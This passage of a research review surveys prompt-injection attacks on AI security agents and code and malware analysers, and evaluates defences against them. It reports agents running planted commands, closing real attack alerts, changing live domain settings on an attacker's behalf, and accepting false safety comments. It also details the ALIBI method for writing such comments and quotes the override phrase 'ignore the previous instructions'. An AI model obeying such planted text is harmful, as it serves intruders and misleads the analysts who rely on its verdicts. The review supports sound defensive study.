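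Disguise strongly affected whether attacks succeeded. GPT-4o resisted all five attempts at an attack that openly claimed to override the system, but ran a command that cited a made-up procedure in all five of its trials. Devstral justified a planted command by saying that the log documented the solution.

The last column of the table shows the results when the agent was also told to report its findings without making any repairs. The instruction nearly eliminated the problem for every model except Llama. It is useful for an agent that only investigates, though removing the agent's ability to run commands would be safer. It does not help a company that wants its agent to make repairs.

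### Noticing an injection and resisting it

Shah concludes that detecting an injection and resisting it are separate abilities. Sonnet 4.6 flagged an injection in 115 of its 160 trials and ran a dangerous command in 31. These counts don't prove Shah's conclusion, because they total only 146, so the model may never have run a dangerous command in a trial where it flagged an injection. The same is true of Opus 4.6, which flagged an injection in 128 trials and ran a dangerous command in 25.

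Opus 4.6 also ran dangerous commands in 9 of 50 trials (18%) on harmless control logs, slightly more often than on the poisoned ones. Some of its dangerous commands may therefore have had nothing to do with the attacks, although 14 of the 25 were exact copies of planted commands. Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands on the harmless logs, so the attacks probably did influence it, even though it never copied a planted command.

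One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs better supports Shah's conclusion. The model detected that a planted command would send data to a suspicious address, but it removed only the address and ran the rest of the command, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Two models made a similar mistake in the Friendly Fire attack.

The commercial filters did much worse than the best models at detecting the attacks. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught 1 of the 32 and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one and also flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls.

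Shah reports that the filters did detect the same planted text when it appeared without the surrounding log, but gives no figures. If that is right, the timestamps, service names and error messages around the text made it look legitimate. Google told Shah that its vulnerability reward programme does not cover ways around such filters.

An attacker can also split planted instructions across several log entries, so that a filter working one entry at a time checks only fragments while the model processes them together. This succeeded 76.4% of the time in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The short length of most log fields therefore hinders attackers less than it seems to.

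In the same July 2026 study, unsplit attacks on three commercial models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filters, stricter instructions and output checks lowered the success rate to 8.4%, but an intruder who sends many requests could still succeed.

### Attacks that agents miss without any planted text

An agent can also close an alert about a real attack when nobody has tried to mislead it. In October 2026, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues measured these errors in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity through working monitoring software and had five common types of agent investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. The five types missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

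Of the 225 alerts, 220 came from scans for hidden web pages or for weaknesses in WordPress, a system for running websites. Scans are much less serious than break-ins, so these errors are less alarming than they sound. But when an agent's searches for related activity found nothing, four of the five types of agent dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An intruder might therefore escape notice by keeping their activity out of the places an agent searches, without writing any text aimed at the agent.

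Asking an agent to review its own decision produced worse results. One type of agent corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones. Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which a separate agent challenges each decision and another judges the dispute. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, close to the 18% that were attacks. The researchers did not test the system on planted text, so a false explanation in the logs might still persuade all the agents.

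### Attackers who try again

The attacks by Shah and by Pandey and Bhujang were fixed in advance. In November 2026, Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested two newer Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The models reviewed alerts in a simulation based on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure.

Fixed instructions caused Flash-Lite to close only one additional attack case and had no effect on Gemini 4. This agrees with Pandey and Bhujang's result for direct overrides and suggests that newer models have not become more vulnerable to them.

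The adaptive attacker was a small language model that wrote text for the fields an intruder would control, such as a program's command line or the stated reason for an access request. It learned only whether the alert stayed open, then tried again. Canale excluded cases that a model closed even without planted text (19 of 46 for Flash-Lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4).

| Model | Remaining cases closed after one attempt | After all attempts | After all attempts, with limits on the model |
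|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 56% (eight attempts) | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 17% | 17% (four attempts) | 8% |

The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair. Cover stories contain no instructions, so telling the model to treat every field as data doesn't help.

The results after one attempt are probably closer to what a real intruder could achieve, since an intruder rarely learns whether an agent has closed an alert. However, the attacker in the experiment was a small model with a limited budget, and a skilled person might write better cover stories. Gemini 4's result is also based on only four successes in 24 cases.

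Under the limits in the last column, a model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and a separate risk score was below 0.9. Canale also built a complete system in which fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. In three simulated periods, Gemini 4 decided the outcome of only 25 of the 127 detected attacks, and it hid none of them. The adaptive attacker then targeted seven attacks. It got two of the alerts closed, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that the attacker could not write to. But in three new periods, Gemini 4 hid 4 of 23 attacks even though no text had been planted.

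Tenet presented its attack at the security conference DEF CON in August 2026. The attack starts with a request that the internet company Cloudflare blocks and logs. The attacker disguises the request's user-agent string as a finding from a security scanner. When someone asks an agent to review the errors, the agent acts on the fake finding. In one demonstration, an agent changed a company's domain settings so that its web and email traffic could go to the attacker.

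SC Media reports a 90% success rate for this attack against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran a planted command in LogJack. The tests used different planted text and different software around the model, and SC Media does not give the number of attempts. Tenet also sells protection against such attacks. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 was clearly not immune to poisoned logs, despite its perfect score in LogJack.

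Tenet also found that one agent can pass the planted text to another. When the coding agent Cursor queried Sentry about an error, Sentry's agent read the false report and presented the attacker's fix as its own conclusion. Cursor relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's program.

### An attacker trained against an automated defender

Some security teams use security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) systems, which carry out defensive measures automatically. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, May 2026) tested such a defence against an attacker that had practised on it. The defender consisted of five cooperating programs, trained by trial and error, that restore a machine when they find malicious files on it. It was not a language model, and no one planted text in the logs.

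The attacker's language model chose a general goal and a target every 20 steps, or when an action failed. At every step, a second program chose one of ten actions, such as scanning a machine or exploiting a service. This program had learned from thousands of practice rounds, with rewards for progress through an attack and for following the language model's plan.

| Attacker | Rounds with at least one machine compromised |
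|---|---|
| Small Qwen3 model with trained program | 200 of 200 |
| Foundation-Sec, a security model, with trained program | 188 of 200 |
| Best of 14 language models alone | 60 of 200 |
| Trained program alone | 0 of 200 |

The combination was clearly effective, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage. The trained program used rewards designed for the combined attacker, and without a plan to follow, it repeated one scanning action. Several language models never attempted an exploit, so the defender did not have to stop them.

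The attacker also had a modest goal, to compromise one machine in a round of up to 500 steps, so its 200 successes do not mean that it took over the whole network every time. The study mainly suggests that an attacker who can practise against a fixed defence may learn to get past it reliably. It provides little evidence about whether a language model defending the network would treat a false log entry as true.

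### From synthetic logs to real ones

Pandey and Bhujang used program-generated logs, and the planted text always reached the model intact. Real monitoring software may shorten long fields, change characters or discard fields it does not need. These changes could break a forged marker, but they could also remove signs that would have helped the model detect the attack.

An attack can also fail if the agent never reads the poisoned entry. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a test of a system that searches the logs for relevant entries and then summarises them, so the search has to find the planted text before it can mislead anyone. The attack succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs across five open models and nine sets of conditions. That rate is not directly comparable with the others.

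Seymour, of the software company Salesforce, addressed these obstacles in *Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON presentation in August 2026. Seymour catalogued the fields that an attacker can write to and that survive in a working company's monitoring software, then tested whether text planted in each one reaches and influences the agents. Such tests could show which of the laboratory attacks would work against a company's actual systems.

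Handwritten attacks, by contrast, may understate the risk. Shah wrote one set of attacks for all eight models and did not revise them after a failure. Pandey and Bhujang did not let their attacker learn from the model's answers. Canale did let the attacker learn, but only in a simulation where about 49 attacks a day hit a company of 200 people. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, an analyst or agent would have more reason to believe a plausible cover story, because most such stories would be true.

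## Experiments with misleading comments in source code

An opponent has much more room for a false explanation in source code than in a log field. Programmers write comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, to explain what their code does and what it relies on. An agent that audits the code reads these comments too. It may correctly notice that a line could crash the program, but still report the code as safe because it trusts a false comment saying that another part of the program prevents the crash. The agent can't simply ignore comments, because many are true and describe code that it can't see.

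### Changing the program or only its comments

An attacker who changes the program can fix the flaw a reviewer objects to and leave another vulnerability in place. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SEND, a package that serves files over the web. An AI reviewer objected that visitors could reach neighbouring folders. The attacker fixed this and won approval, but the reviewer missed that the program still followed shortcuts to files outside the permitted folder.

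An attacker who changes only the comments leaves the flaw unchanged. The added text can be meaningless. *Semantics-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026), for example, covers strings that a computer optimises to make a detector miss a flaw. By contrast, a person could read a false comment about the code's safety and check the claim.

Some comments hide flaws without misleading a model. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source code scanners. In Cisco's ai-deep-sast, a standard marker makes the scanning engine ignore a line, and the report doesn't mention the omission. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review skips all changes to a file if any line contains a label meant for machine-generated code. A better model would not help in either case, because the harness applies these rules itself.

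### How ALIBI writes a false safety claim

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, automated the writing of persuasive comments. Their attacker controls a coding agent that contributes a new function to a project, and can test comments on a local copy of the detector. The flaw is a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a memory address that is empty, usually causing a crash. The attack has three phases:

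1. **Write working but vulnerable code.** The attacker's model writes the function with the flaw in it. The project must still build and pass any tests it has.
2. **Write a false safety claim.** The attacker submits the function without a comment and reads the detector's explanation of the flaw. It looks for an assumption that the verdict depends on, then writes a comment contradicting it. The comment must appeal to something outside the file, so that the detector can't disprove it. The attacker tries ten versions in different styles.
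3. **Refine the claim.** If all ten fail, the attacker rewrites each one in light of the detector's response, for up to five rounds.

One of the test functions was compile_bag_node, from a library that searches text for patterns. Some patterns have a condition, a "then" part and an optional "else" part. The attacker's version of the function used the "then" part without checking that it existed. The detector OpenVul flagged the function. Its explanation was that an error in the parser, which reads the pattern, could leave a part empty.

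The attacker then added a comment saying that the parser always fills in the necessary parts and that Frama-C, a real tool for proving facts about programs, had verified this. OpenVul cited the invented verification as a reason to call the function safe, and the attacker didn't need to refine the comment.

### How often the comments worked

Wu and Nita-Rotaru began with 184 programming tasks based on real flaws that developers had fixed. In 39 tasks, the attacker never produced code that would build. A separate model rejected another 17 results as broken or not vulnerable, and the researchers excluded three more, leaving 125. They counted an attack only if the detector had found the flaw before they added a comment.

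| Detector | Underlying model | Flaws found without comments | Changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B | 115 | 112 (97.4%) |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B | 113 | 103 (91.2%) |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o mini | 111 | 106 (95.5%) |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 105 | 105 (100%) |

The attack also worked on 73–100% of use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released. A smaller attacking model succeeded 77–98% of the time on the 46 working functions it wrote.

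A fixed comment stating that the pointer was not null succeeded only 2.6–17.3% of the time. Tailoring the comments probably explains much of the difference, but the adaptive attacker also had up to 60 attempts at each flaw, compared with one for the fixed comment. The detectors' verdicts also vary between runs. VulTrial found 105 of the uncommented flaws in one run and 98 in another. If a detector had a 3% chance of wrongly calling a function safe on each attempt, 60 independent attempts would produce at least one such error in 84% of cases.

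Chance can't explain all of the results, though. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed only 26% of the time, but the first ten comments changed 43–100% of verdicts, depending on the detector. The detectors also repeated the comments' false claims in their explanations. Submitting the uncommented code 60 times would show how much of the final success rate was due to chance.

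Wu and Nita-Rotaru then compared the ten styles. They refined each style separately and shared successful comments across styles, so that a style would not fail just because the attacker hadn't thought of a good argument.

| Style of comment | Success across the four detectors |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step security analysis | 81.1% |
| Report from the code checker Coverity | 73.8% |
| List of the places that call the function | 73.1% |
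| Proof from Frama-C | 72.4% |
| Report from the Clang code checker | 70.2% |
| Results of testing with many generated inputs | 70.0% |
| Short plain note | 68.7% |
| Informal note from a user | 57.1% |
| Disabled check in the code | 52.0% |
| List of passed tests | 46.4% |

The short note was nearly as effective as the fake tool reports, so a claim's content seems to matter more than its apparent authority. The three weakest styles left room for doubt. For example, VulnLLM-R's output included the objections that tests might not cover every situation and that a disabled check doesn't run.

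### Why a debate helped the attacker

VulTrial, which failed every time, has four agents argue about the code. A security researcher lists possible flaws, a code author responds to each, a moderator summarises the dispute, and a review board decides. The debate is meant to reduce false alarms.

In the compile_bag_node case, the researcher objected that the guarantee in the comment might not always hold. The code author replied that the guarantee was fundamental to the design, which convinced the board. The code author's argument in effect came from the attacker's comment, and none of the agents had evidence to refute it.

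This happened in only 30% of the successful attacks on VulTrial. In the other 70%, the comment had already convinced the researcher. Wu and Nita-Rotaru didn't test GPT-4o without the debate, so it is unclear how much the debate added to the failure rate.

### Four defences

Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested four ways to stop unverifiable claims from overruling evidence in the code:

- **Instruction.** The prompt tells the detector to distrust comments and rely only on code.
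- **Code-first reasoning.** The detector first reaches a verdict from the code alone, then may change it only if it finds a genuine mistake. Both steps happen in the same response.
- **Separate analysis.** The detector analyses a copy of the code without comments in a separate call. It then receives that analysis along with the commented code.
- **Removal.** Another language model deletes comments that it can't verify from the visible code before the detector reads it.

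In the table, the first figure is the attack success rate with the original comments, and the second is the rate after the attacker refined the comments against the defence.

| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% → 97.4% | 62.8% → 91.2% | 43.2% → 95.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Instruction | 67.0% → 93.9% | 70.8% → 93.8% | 17.1% → 42.3% | 86.7% → 99.0% |
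| Code-first reasoning | 51.3% → 91.3% | 65.5% → 92.9% | 24.3% → 48.6% | 90.5% → 100% |
| Separate analysis | 18.3% → 49.6% | 0% → 0% | 35.1% → 49.5% | 60.0% → 96.2% |
| Removal (measured differently) | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Instructions not to trust comments often failed because the false claim was still in the detector's input while it reasoned. OpenVul and VulTrial wrote that the comment shouldn't be trusted, but later stated its claim as fact. A separate analysis prevents this at first because the detector assesses the code before it receives the comment.

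The later steps also have to preserve that view. VulnLLM-R always kept it, but VulTrial's agents could argue that the first analysis was mistaken. Vul-RAG, which compares code with descriptions of past flaws, ran a new search after the separate analysis and could change its verdict based on the results. For Vul-RAG, the simple instruction worked slightly better than the separate analysis.

The figures for removal are not comparable with the others, although they look much better. They are the share of comments that got past the filter, using each style's successful or final comment from the earlier attack. With ten styles per flaw, a rate of 2.5% could mean that a comment got through for up to a quarter of the flaws. The attacker also didn't revise its comments to get past the filter, for example by making the visible code seem to support a false claim.

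### What removing comments costs

Deleting every comment would stop ALIBI completely, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject this because earlier research found that comments help detectors. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested comment removal on newer models, using 100 short programs with one flaw each, and the results were mixed. Removing the comments lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's from 94% to 96.9% and GPT-5.2's from 91.9% to 95.9%. Thornton advises against removal, but DeepSeek's drop amounts to about four programs and could be due to chance.

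The greater harm from removing comments may be false alarms. An accurate comment often describes guarantees made elsewhere in the program, and a detector that never sees it may report safe code as flawed. Neither study measured this effect. All of ALIBI's test functions were vulnerable, so a detector that labeled every function vulnerable would have scored perfectly.

Thornton got the best results, 96.9% detection overall, by giving the models findings from conventional code checkers and asking them to verify each one. The test favoured this method because Thornton had confirmed that such checkers could find all the flaws. Three conventional checkers found only 13 of the 125 flaws in ALIBI, so their findings would have helped much less there.

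### Newer models and other kinds of context

Thornton's main result was that false comments, including invented records of security audits, had no statistically significant effect on any of eight models. This seems to contradict ALIBI, but Thornton wrote the comments in advance and never revised them, and ALIBI's fixed comment also usually failed. Thornton's programs were also short and self-contained, which left fewer places where an invented safeguard could be.

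ALIBI's attacker had two advantages that a real one might lack: it could read the detector's explanations, and its targets ran on small or old models. Gong and colleagues tested newer models, using Claude Code with Sonnet 5 and Codex with GPT-5.5 to review proposed changes containing 159 real flaws. An attack modelled on ALIBI got only two of the 159 flaws past each reviewer. However, this attack used one style of comment and at most five submissions, whereas ALIBI used ten styles and 60 attempts. The reviewers could also run the code, so they didn't have to rely on the comments.

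Revising the program worked better, succeeding for 33 flaws against Sonnet 5 and 25 against GPT-5.5. About ten of the 33 succeeded on the first submission, before the attacker had any feedback to learn from, so those were ordinary oversights by Sonnet 5. When Sonnet 5 gave only its verdict, without a location or explanation, successes fell from 33 to 19.

Misleading claims still helped the attacker when they accompanied a partial repair. An attacker who could revise the code, edit its description and reply to the reviewer succeeded for 70 of the 159 flaws (44%) against Sonnet 5. In one case, the attacker blocked one route to a flaw and claimed that the fix also blocked a second, which the reviewer accepted without tracing the code. Newer reviewers may therefore reject a claim of safety that has no support but accept one that is partly true.

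Gong and colleagues tried several defences on the 33 successful attacks. Telling Sonnet 5 to check whether each revision removed the underlying flaw stopped 23, while switching to the newer Fable 5.1 with the original instructions stopped 18. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers had selected attacks that beat the ordinary review once, and repeating that review might have stopped some of them. None of the defences rejected the developers' genuine repairs.

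When Evron ran GPT-6 Astra in RepoAudit, an open-source code scanner, a planted comment with a false safety claim made even this model drop a real flaw in one of three runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The harness may matter as much as the model. Codex Security dismisses a finding only if evidence in the code contradicts it. A review tool from Trail of Bits counts safety comments as possible protection, although its model is supposed to check them.

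Claims about code can also come from outside the file. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code and changed only what they were told about it. The models' detection and false-alarm rates moved by similar amounts, so the context changed how readily they reported flaws without making them better at finding them. The wording of the task had the largest average effect (33.2%), followed by an earlier scan result (23.5%) and the author's reputation (18.4%).

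An attacker usually can't change the wording of the task, but may be able to fake author details and scan reports. In a simulated code-review system, such forgeries made a model miss up to 97% of the flaws it had previously found. Telling the models to ignore this context did not prevent the effect.

### Malware analysers

Malware analysts face a similar problem, except that the whole program is hostile. After finding a real script with text aimed at AI reviewers, Cloudflare added false safety notices to 100 malicious scripts and tested seven models on them. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that as few as 20 notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but that models often treated a thousand or more as suspicious.

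Cloudflare concludes that the notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Average detection in such files was 53.3%, compared with 67.3% for all scripts without notices. File size may explain much of this gap, because the same number of notices makes up a smaller share of a larger file. With or without notices, detection was near 100% for scripts under 500 kilobytes and 12–18% for those over three megabytes. An attacker may therefore gain more by hiding malicious code in a large, ordinary library than by adding misleading notices.

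Analysts often receive programs as binaries, files of machine code that lack the programmer's comments but can still contain other text. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) hid false analysis results in a string that the program appeared to need, so that the software producing the binary would not discard it. When their agent used Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into readable code, to examine a program that prints "Hello, World!", it reported that the program prints Fibonacci numbers.

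The attack was built for a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the single-function examples also fooled the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The experiment covered only four simple programs. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that a trained classifier could detect such strings, but less reliably when the attacker disguised them.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested two models on clean and doctored versions of 20 programs. The models proposed an unsafe action that the attacker had planted in 35 of 40 doctored cases and in none of the 40 clean ones. Marking text from the binary as data reduced the number of unsafe proposals from 35 to 15. A separate program checked whether the analyst had authorised each action. It blocked all 15 unsafe proposals and allowed all 40 legitimate requests.

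Santos-Grueiro also tested false evidence that contained no instruction. Several analysis tools may display the same planted string, which can make it look like several independent findings. An automated check that counted these findings separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims about what the programs did. When the check grouped findings by their origin, it rejected all the false claims and still accepted all 40 true ones. Grouping findings this way requires a reliable record of where each one came from, which the harness can keep outside the model.

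## Experiments on instructions, filters and training as defences

Developers can mark untrusted text as data to get the agent to refuse instructions injected into it, as Santos-Grueiro did with text from binaries. They can also filter the text before the agent reads it, or train the model to resist attacks. Some versions of each defence have stopped nearly every attack written in advance, but most of those versions failed once the attacker could adapt. Nearly all the tests used everyday office tasks, such as handling email and bank payments, so they are only indirect evidence about security agents.

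### Marking and ranking text

Spotlighting, a common form of marking, puts special characters around each tool output and tells the model how to treat the marked text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool output. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email that tells AI readers to answer in French, sandwiching makes the request for a summary the last thing the model reads.

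*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks in which some emails, files and web pages contain injections. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Study | No defence | Marking | Repeating the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Shi and colleagues | 54.5% | 51.5% | 29.9% |
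| Qwen3-4B | He and colleagues | 33.3% | 29.1% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | He and colleagues | 13.5% | 11.0% | 6.6% |

The two studies count successes differently, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Marking barely helped, while repeating the request roughly halved the attack success rate. On Qwen3-4B, an attack that forges the delimiters between speakers in a chat succeeded 45.7% of the time with marking and 46.2% without it.

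Developers can also use an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool output. OpenAI trained such a hierarchy into its open model GPT-OSS-20B, but He and colleagues still hijacked that model in 47.3% of attempts with fixed attacks. They had no copy of the model without the hierarchy to compare it with, so the hierarchy may have prevented other attacks. A hierarchy also requires the model to apply the ranking while reading hostile text, and the code-reviewing models in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's study often relied on comments they had just been told to distrust.

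### Filters that read the text first

A filter inspects a tool output before the agent acts on it. Many filters are small classifiers trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. PromptArmor, which Shi and colleagues designed, uses a general-purpose language model instead:

1. The harness sends each tool output to a guard model and asks whether it contains a prompt injection.
2. If the answer is yes, the guard model copies out the injected passage.
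3. A program finds that passage in the original text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it.
4. The agent receives the rest of the text and continues with the user's task.

PromptArmor was tested on 629 AgentDojo scenarios against four fixed attacks, with an agent running on GPT-4.1. An injected task counted as a success for the attacker if any of the four attacks achieved it.

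| Guard model | Harmless outputs flagged | Injections missed | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

When GPT-4.1 acted as a guard, it detected almost every injection, but when it acted as an agent, it obeyed more than half of them. A model can apparently recognise an injection when detection is its only task and still follow it while doing another task.

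The guard model has to be reasonably capable. GPT-3.5 did not recognise the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition to its instructions cut the share of attacks it missed from 60% to 16% but raised its false alarms from almost none to 11%. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of harmless outputs. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of attacks instead.

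However, all four attacks used conspicuous wording, such as "ignore the previous instructions" or headings that announced an important message. Disguised attacks are harder to detect. Shah found that commercial filters missed nearly all the repair advice planted in cloud logs.

Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor with AgentVigil, a program that repeatedly rewrites attacks and keeps the ones that work. Its five best attacks succeeded only 0.34% of the time against PromptArmor, but they were weak even against agents with no defence. There they succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 70% for attacks that AgentVigil had developed without PromptArmor in place. AgentVigil probably had few successes to build on, so the test is little evidence of how well PromptArmor would stop a more capable attacker.

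MELON, another kind of filter, detects an injection by its effects instead of its wording. It runs the agent a second time with the same tool outputs, but replaces the user's request with a request to summarise them. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool outputs rather than the user's request, so MELON raises an alarm. MELON reduced attack success to 3.2% in the PromptArmor study. However, it can block legitimate actions that depend on what the agent has read.

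### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Let *p* be the share of tool outputs that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile outputs the filter detects, and *f* the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 1 in 10,000 outputs is hostile, and a filter flags 99% of hostile outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged outputs, or about 1%, are hostile.

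Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more here than detecting more attacks. With the rates that Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, about 12% of alarms would be correct. With GPT-4.1, which missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms, less than 2% would be.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system handles it. A person who has to review every alarm may soon stop paying attention, and a harness that deletes flagged text may remove information the agent needs. In He and colleagues' tests, the harness discarded the whole tool output when the classifier PromptGuard flagged it, and agents on Qwen3-4B completed only 25.5% of the users' tasks under attack, compared with 44.5% without any filter. PromptArmor avoids much of this loss by deleting only the suspicious passage.

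Security text makes false alarms more likely because so much of it looks hostile. An analyst's agent has to read phishing emails that contain urgent orders, malware samples that contain harmful commands, and vulnerability reports that explain how to run exploits. If such text raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 1% to 10%, only about one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

In *SecureCAI*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter lowered the average score on harmless security tasks from 91.5% to 75.0%, and 45.8% of attacks still succeeded.

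The rarity of attacks is mainly a problem for agents in a security operations centre (SOC), which read huge numbers of ordinary log entries. A penetration-testing agent on a hostile server could encounter attacks far more often. If one in ten of the outputs it read were hostile, 92% of a filter's alarms would be correct at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 52% at a 10% rate.

Deleting the text is also a poor defence for a SOC agent, because the text may be the best evidence of an intruder. The harness could instead keep the original for a human analyst and give the agent a cleaned copy with a note describing what was removed.

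### Training a model to prefer the safe answer

Training can teach a model to ignore injections without a separate filter. In preference optimisation, each training example has an input *x* and two possible answers. For an email with an injection, the preferred answer *y*₊ might be the summary the user wanted, and the rejected answer *y*₋ might obey the injection. Direct preference optimisation, a common version of the method, minimises this loss over many such examples:

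L = −log σ(β log[π(*y*₊|*x*)/π₀(*y*₊|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*₋|*x*)/π₀(*y*₋|*x*)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed copy of the original model assigns to the same answer. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original.

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the value inside σ becomes log 2 − log ½ = 1.39, σ(1.39) is 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. The model is now more likely to give the safe answer on this example, but a lower loss on it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour when an attacker words the injection differently.

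### SecureCAI and its security data

SecureCAI applies preference optimisation to assistants that read logs, emails and malware. It builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Ali and colleagues wrote five principles for security work, including refusing to run commands found in the material being analysed, keeping the analyst's instructions separate from that material, and never playing down a threat because of instructions in it.

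Training first uses answers revised to follow these principles, then pairs in which one answer follows them better than the other. Extra terms in the loss are meant to penalise dangerous patterns such as command sequences, make known unsafe answers less likely, and preserve performance on normal tasks. In the complete loss as printed, the term for unsafe answers has the wrong sign, so minimising the loss would make those answers more likely. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's stated aim is the opposite.

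SecureCAI reduced average attack success from 80.4% to 4.3%, a 94.7% reduction.

| Attack | Samples | Success against the base model | Success against SecureCAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in logs | 12,450 | 87.3% | 4.2% |
| Instructions in emails | 8,320 | 82.1% | 3.8% |
| Instructions in malware | 5,180 | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| Direct attacks by a user | 15,670 | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| Inputs too long for the model | 3,240 | 68.2% | 3.2% |
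| Triggers for hidden behaviour | 6,890 | 73.5% | 4.6% |

Only the top three rows, about half of the samples, are injections in security material. The direct attacks come from HarmBench, a collection built for testing jailbreaks.

The headline reduction also depends on a weak baseline. Ali and colleagues never name the base model, which they describe as having no safety training. Their example of a poisoned log contains an overt instruction to ignore the model's instructions and report no anomalies. Pandey and Bhujang's direct overrides never got GPT-4o mini to classify a malicious entry as benign, so an 87.3% attack success rate suggests that the base model was much easier to manipulate. Compared with ordinary Constitutional AI, under which 40.4% of attacks succeeded, SecureCAI's reduction is 89%.

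The SecureCAI paper gives 51,750 as both the number of preference pairs used in training and the number of attack samples in the test. If these are the same samples, SecureCAI was tested on attacks it had been trained to resist. A separate test is more informative because it used four kinds of attack that were not in the training data. SecureCAI let through 7.9% of these attacks, compared with 50.5% for ordinary Constitutional AI.

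The 95.1% accuracy on harmless tasks is an average of three different measures: a combined score for detecting log anomalies, accuracy in recognising phishing, and human ratings of malware explanations. The base model averaged 91.5% on the same 15,000 samples, so SecureCAI appears to have improved the assistant's normal work as well.

Most of the protection remained without preference training, with attack success at 12.4% compared with 80.4% for the base model. Removing the security principles weakened the defence more, raising attack success to 18.9%.

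Ali and colleagues list adaptive attacks among their methods but give no success rate for them. They report a score above 0.92 for adherence to the principles under the strongest attacks. That score measures how closely an answer's vector resembles the vectors of the written principles, so an answer that discusses a principle could score well while breaking it.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues ran the missing kind of test on 12 other defences. Their automated attacks repeatedly generate attack texts, score how well each works, keep the best, and use the results to generate better ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts. In another, the attacking model learns from its successes. A third uses the target model's internal calculations to choose words. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences.

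The table shows results for the ten defences that aren't specifically for jailbreaks.

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeating the request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Preference optimisation | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
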